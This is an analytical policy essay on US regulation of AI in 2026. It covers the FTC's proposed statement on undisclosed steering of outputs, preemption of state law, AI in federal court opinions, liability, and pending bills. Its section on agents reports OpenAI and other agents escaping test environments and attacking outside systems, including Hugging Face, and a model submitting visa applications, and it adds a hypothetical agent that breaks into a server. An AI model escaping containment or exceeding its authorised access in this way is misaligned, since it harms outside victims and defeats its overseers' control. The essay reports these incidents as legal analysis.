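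The FTC then applies this theory to changes made to comply with state law. Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by expected job performance. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, the vendor adjusts the rankings so that the software rejects fewer women, and tells nobody. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor may have deceived the employer, and its wish to comply with Colorado law is no defense. The vendor could avoid the problem with a disclosure prominent and lasting enough to change what customers expect, but a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

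Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, supported part of the agency's proposed policy statement. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he argued that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it materially different objectives. He also argued that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established analysis.

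#### Whether steering deceives anyone

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) agrees that Section 5 generally covers AI companies and that a national AI policy could be better than a patchwork of state laws. But it doubts that the FTC can find a misleading claim. OpenAI has told users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google and others give similar warnings. None of the policies ICLE reviewed promises complete ideological neutrality.

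A warning that a system makes mistakes answers only part of the FTC's argument, because it does not disclose that the developer has deliberately given the system another goal. Similarly, a shop that warns its scales are imprecise has not disclosed that it sets them to read high. The FTC would still have to find a claim about the system's goals that reasonable customers relied on, and its argument depends heavily on that claim being implicit.

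Other critics reject the idea that a chatbot has an accurate original form that steering distorts. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from labeled data, but argue that it has none for a chatbot's behavior as a whole. Developers make a raw language model useful by training it further on human preferences, so every finished chatbot already reflects somebody's choices.

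In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects to the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition that developers fine-tune to work equally well on Black and white faces. This correction makes the system more accurate. The FTC had faulted Rite Aid for not testing accuracy at all.

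The critics are right that the two goals often go together, but they don't always. If a vendor equalizes selection rates between groups that differ on whatever the model predicts, its predictions can get worse. But if the model predicts whom past managers would have hired, making those predictions less accurate may make the model better at identifying who can do the job. The FTC would have to determine which had happened before it could say that anyone had suppressed accuracy.

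#### Speech

The First Amendment objection relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Public Knowledge and its co-signers argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model, and that the FTC favors one side of a political dispute by singling out "so-called 'equity'". They add that a later commission could use the same power against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccines. ICLE, which is much friendlier to the administration's aims, makes a similar argument.

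Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial judgment. This would be a good reply if a company advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to favor one party. It works less well if the only misleading statement is one the FTC infers from the chatbot's answers, because the commission would then have to judge the answers themselves.

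#### Preemption

The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argues that it may do so by implication where the two conflict. The commission reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The principle is sensible, but ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both it and the FTC Act. Under the proposal, companies could obey both by adjusting the system and telling people they have done so. ICLE contrasts this with *PLIVA v. Mensing*, in which federal rules prevented makers of generic drugs from changing their labels as state law required.

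State law can also be preempted if it obstructs the purpose of a federal law. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could argue that Colorado's law encourages undisclosed distortion by pressing developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain. ICLE replies that courts look for such a purpose in a statute's text and structure, and that federal and state consumer protection laws have long coexisted. EPIC argues that companies that discriminate are the ones likely to be violating Section 5, and that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey state law.

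The preemption argument looks like the weakest part of the proposal. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposed policy statement with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Arnold & Porter considers it unclear whether a company could satisfy the FTC by telling users that it designs its outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law, which a final version could answer. If so, most of the supposed conflict with Colorado law disappears.

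## Whether existing laws are enough, or Congress should pass an AI statute

People who think the United States can manage without a general AI law usually argue that AI's harms are already illegal, that the agency in each field knows that field best, that responding to demonstrated harm hinders innovation less than writing rules in advance, and that the threat of liability makes developers careful. The last claim depends on the first, because a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit that no law supports.

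FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made most of the arguments for relying on existing laws. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, he said the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (2026). In September he said it was too early for new laws, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He would consider new authorities if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient. The argument about liability comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House.

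Ferguson supports some legislation. At the April hearing he also wanted a national framework to protect children, communities and creators, and said that "Congress has to set the rules for the road". He objected to a law like the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across many fields at once.

### Harms that old statutes recognize

It is easy to find AI harms that are already illegal, such as Workado's false advertising or iTutorGroup's age cutoff, but much harder to know how typical they are. For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson and two colleagues approached this problem by reading what federal judges had written about AI.

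The team searched a government archive for opinions that mentioned AI in the first ten pages and found 727 from 2006 to April 2026. One member read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559. The team developed categories by hand on small batches, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. When two people checked 50 of those labels for the topic of the dispute, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

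In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation, as when somebody filed a document that a chatbot had written. The other 342 were disputes about AI itself:

| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
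| Competition | 18 |

Yu and Hutson compared 342 court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI failures and harms. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15 percent of the incidents but only about 6 percent of the opinions. Another 261 incidents concerned safety failures and technical limitations, which had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Yu and Hutson conclude that federal court outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes cover.

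The percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion. The database can include incidents in which no one broke a law or lost anything, and many violations never produce a court opinion. The FTC, for example, settled with Workado through an administrative order. The search would also have missed cases in which the judge wrote "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". The researchers attribute part of the gap to a need to prove discriminatory intent, which constitutional claims require but disparate impact claims against employers do not.

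The evidence in the opinions themselves is more convincing. Judges often dismiss a case before considering what the AI did, because the plaintiff cannot show a concrete injury or agreed to arbitration, or because the claim is barred by Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims about an algorithm that had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithm had contributed to the harm.

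Plaintiffs do better when a statute addresses the specific practice. Many of the privacy disputes relied on an Illinois law that restricts the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, and lets the people affected sue. This supports new legislation, though not necessarily a general AI statute. Congress took the same narrow approach in the Take It Down Act, which criminalizes sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only other FTC commissioner at the time of the hearing, praised the act.

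### Agents that nobody told to attack

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

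The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that it fits these cases badly, because it requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer without authorization. He is concerned that Congress wrote the act for human hackers, though he does not think AI agents act independently of the companies that make them.

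Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to solve a security exercise on the company's own machines, and the agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another firm's server because the answer might be there. The agent may have done this deliberately, in some sense, but the law does not treat it as a person. A company normally has criminal intent only if one of its people does, and here nobody intended a break-in. Carelessness would not be enough either, because the parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that cover reckless or accidental damage apply only to people who accessed the computer intentionally. The act also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design.

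*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who made the same point more broadly. He said agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is slightly overstated for civil cases, because a victim may be able to sue a careless developer for negligence under state law. But negligence law does not help the victim if the developer took reasonable care and the agent escaped anyway.

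Ferguson says people are responsible for their tools. He dislikes language that makes agents sound human because he thinks companies use it to avoid blame. When somebody "tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning works well for a criminal who orders an agent to rob a bank's customers, and Trump's June 2026 order on AI crime deals with such people. It doesn't settle the harder case, in which a tool does something nobody told it to do.

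The FTC has a better answer in Section 5, which does not require intent. The FTC alleged that weak security at the hotel company Wyndham had let hackers steal guests' payment details, and in 2015 a federal appeals court allowed it to pursue the company for unfair practices. The FTC could argue that testing a hacking agent without adequate containment is also unfair. It would still have to show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury, which is harder when the victim is another technology company. Ferguson could bring such a case without abandoning his dissent in Rytr, where a customer would have had to misuse the tool before anyone got hurt.

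On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena an agency can use before deciding whether to sue. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The commission also planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

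The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. If a company told customers that it kept its agents securely contained, and its own records show otherwise, the case could closely resemble the one against Workado. But a company that promised nothing about containment would be harder to sue for deception, even if its agent did the same damage.

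### Agencies that know their fields

Ferguson told the senators that the FTC is good at competition and traditional consumer protection, which it has done for a century, and that it becomes less expert as Congress gives it unrelated jobs. He was talking about college sports, but the argument also applies to AI. A bank examiner already knows what a fair loan decision looks like, while a new AI regulator would have to learn about lending, hiring and medicine.

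But some AI problems do not belong to any one field, such as lending or hiring. An agent that escapes from a test might attack a bank one day and a hospital the next. Trump evidently saw a need for coordination, because in late September he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and its members include Ferguson, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. The federal cybersecurity agency was missing from the group, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

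Congress could pass an AI statute that sets common duties, such as testing and incident reporting, and leave each existing agency to enforce them in its own field. The rules for the government's own AI already work roughly this way. The agencies' expertise is therefore a good argument against creating a single AI regulator, but a weaker one against passing a statute.

### Waiting until harm appears

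At the hearing, Ferguson called early and general regulation of AI "a recipe for killing innovation". He and Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, cited a rule on AI and algorithmic pricing that the FTC had drafted under Biden but never published. Ferguson said the agency's economists had preliminarily estimated the rule's costs, which were "staggering". Cruz mentioned reports of more than $65 billion over ten years.

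Nobody outside the government can check that estimate, because the FTC treats the analysis as privileged. A regulator would also need to know what the rule prevents to judge whether it is worth $6.5 billion a year. Ferguson also said the EU's law had been a disaster for innovation there. The law's effect is hard to judge, because Europe had fewer leading AI companies than the United States before the law existed.

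Still, the general idea is reasonable. Regulators writing rules for a new technology will misjudge some of its dangers, and companies will have to pay to comply with the mistaken rules too. Ferguson prefers to study a problem first, as the FTC is doing with chatbots and children, and then use the results to decide on enforcement.

Relying on existing laws works best when harms are small and money can repair them. A customer who overpaid for a bad AI detector can get a refund, but money can't undo a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's emergency room. Yu and Hutson also note that negligence law typically requires actual harm, so a near miss usually leaves nobody who can sue. If an AI agent escapes and is stopped in time, the incident may be the most useful warning a regulator could get, but it would probably never reach a courtroom. The FTC has somewhat more room because Section 5 lets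 it act on likely injury, but it can do so only if it finds out about the near miss.

### Liability and the incentive to stay quiet

Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Sacks agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

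Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A developer that expects to pay for the whole accident would install the safeguard, because it saves an average of $5 million in accident costs. This works even if no regulator knows the safeguard exists, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

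Now suppose the developer thinks it would have to pay only one time in five, because victims would struggle to prove their case. The average saving falls to $1 million, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying. The same happens if the company has only $100 million to lose before it goes bankrupt. How well liability works therefore depends on the law behind it, and Eastland found legal experts doubtful about that law. Few precedents address how careful a developer must be, or how to divide blame between the company that built a model and the business that used it. Courts have worked out such questions for other products, but only after injuries and years of litigation.

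Liability can also discourage companies from admitting that anything went wrong. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure of an incident during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said a model had submitted visa applications. The task force threatened unspecified consequences, but it cannot create a legal duty or a fine by announcing one, and the safety accord that leading AI companies had signed in September was nonbinding.

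In November the task force discussed leniency, though accounts differ on who would benefit. According to Constantin, who relies on Reuters and an administration spokesperson, it met on 12 November and discussed reporting standards for AI developers and ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the newsletter, the task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and the beneficiaries would be companies affected by AI-driven attacks.

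An unnamed official told 金融界's source instead that the leniency was meant to encourage AI companies themselves to report. That would nearly reverse the October warning. The account centered on attack victims is better sourced, but both could be true if "companies that report in good faith" includes developers. In either version, the task force made a recommendation to regulators and did not change any statute or stop private lawsuits.

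The administration had a sensible reason for considering leniency. Regulators cannot learn from incidents that companies hide, and companies hide more when reporting can lead to a penalty. Congress could require reports, define which incidents count, and limit how agencies may use a report against the company that files it. Without a statute, companies have to trust current officials and their successors to honor any promise of leniency. Even voluntary sharing depends partly on Congress, because the 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

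On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could enforce such commitments. It would probably do so by treating a broken public promise as deception, so a company that never signed would not face such a case.

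### Refunds, staff and elections

The FTC's commissioners say one part of existing law is inadequate. For decades the commission used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for cheated consumers, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the section does not allow this. Meador told the senators that the FTC was working "with one hand tied behind our back", and that billions of dollars had stayed with wrongdoers. In a case against the owner of Pornhub, for example, the commission won restrictions on future conduct but could not recover what Meador said would have been millions of dollars for victims.

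The FTC can still get refunds under some narrower laws, and Ferguson said the agency had returned more than $3.2 billion in a year. But a company that breaks only Section 5 may keep its profits, which weakens the argument from liability. Ferguson has asked Congress since 2023 to restore the FTC's power to get refunds in such cases. Congress could do that by amending one section of the FTC Act, without mentioning AI.

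Enforcement also requires people who understand the technology and can act independently. The Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI has the technical role, but its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An AI statute would not solve these problems by itself. If Congress passed new duties without funding investigators, companies would have more rules to follow but about the same chance of being caught breaking them.

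A change of president can matter as much as a change in the law, as the FTC's reversal on Rytr showed. Trump also fired the commission's two Democrats in March 2025, and Ferguson testified that the president sets the executive branch's priorities. Supporters of an AI statute can fairly say that detailed duties would leave less room for such swings in enforcement, but Trump's order on disparate impact shows that some room would remain. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. An AI law that only federal agencies could enforce would give people much less protection against a change of administration.

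### The bills in Congress

Two proposals from the fall of 2026 address the gap that the agent incidents exposed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

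If an agent escaped from a well-designed test and did $3 million of damage to a hospital's computers, the hospital would probably get nothing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because nobody intended the break-in. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the hospital would not have to prove intent, but the developer could still defend itself by showing that its limits on the agent were reasonable. Trahan's draft would hold the developer responsible even if those limits were reasonable.

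Trahan's approach spares the hospital from proving what went wrong inside a system it has never seen. It also gives developers a reason to look for safeguards that no court would yet expect. But careful developers pay too, which may keep some useful products off the market or favor companies large enough to absorb the losses. The Hawley-Murphy standard is easier on careful companies, but courts would need to decide what counts as a reasonable limit on hacking ability, and they have almost no precedents.

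Neither proposal is a general AI statute, and neither would help someone who wants to know why a model rejected her job application. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has circulated a broader discussion draft that follows the priorities in Trump's framework and covers children's safety, creators' rights, AI's effects on communities, and censorship.

Neither the Hawley-Murphy bill nor Trahan's draft appears to have advanced since the November midterm elections. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
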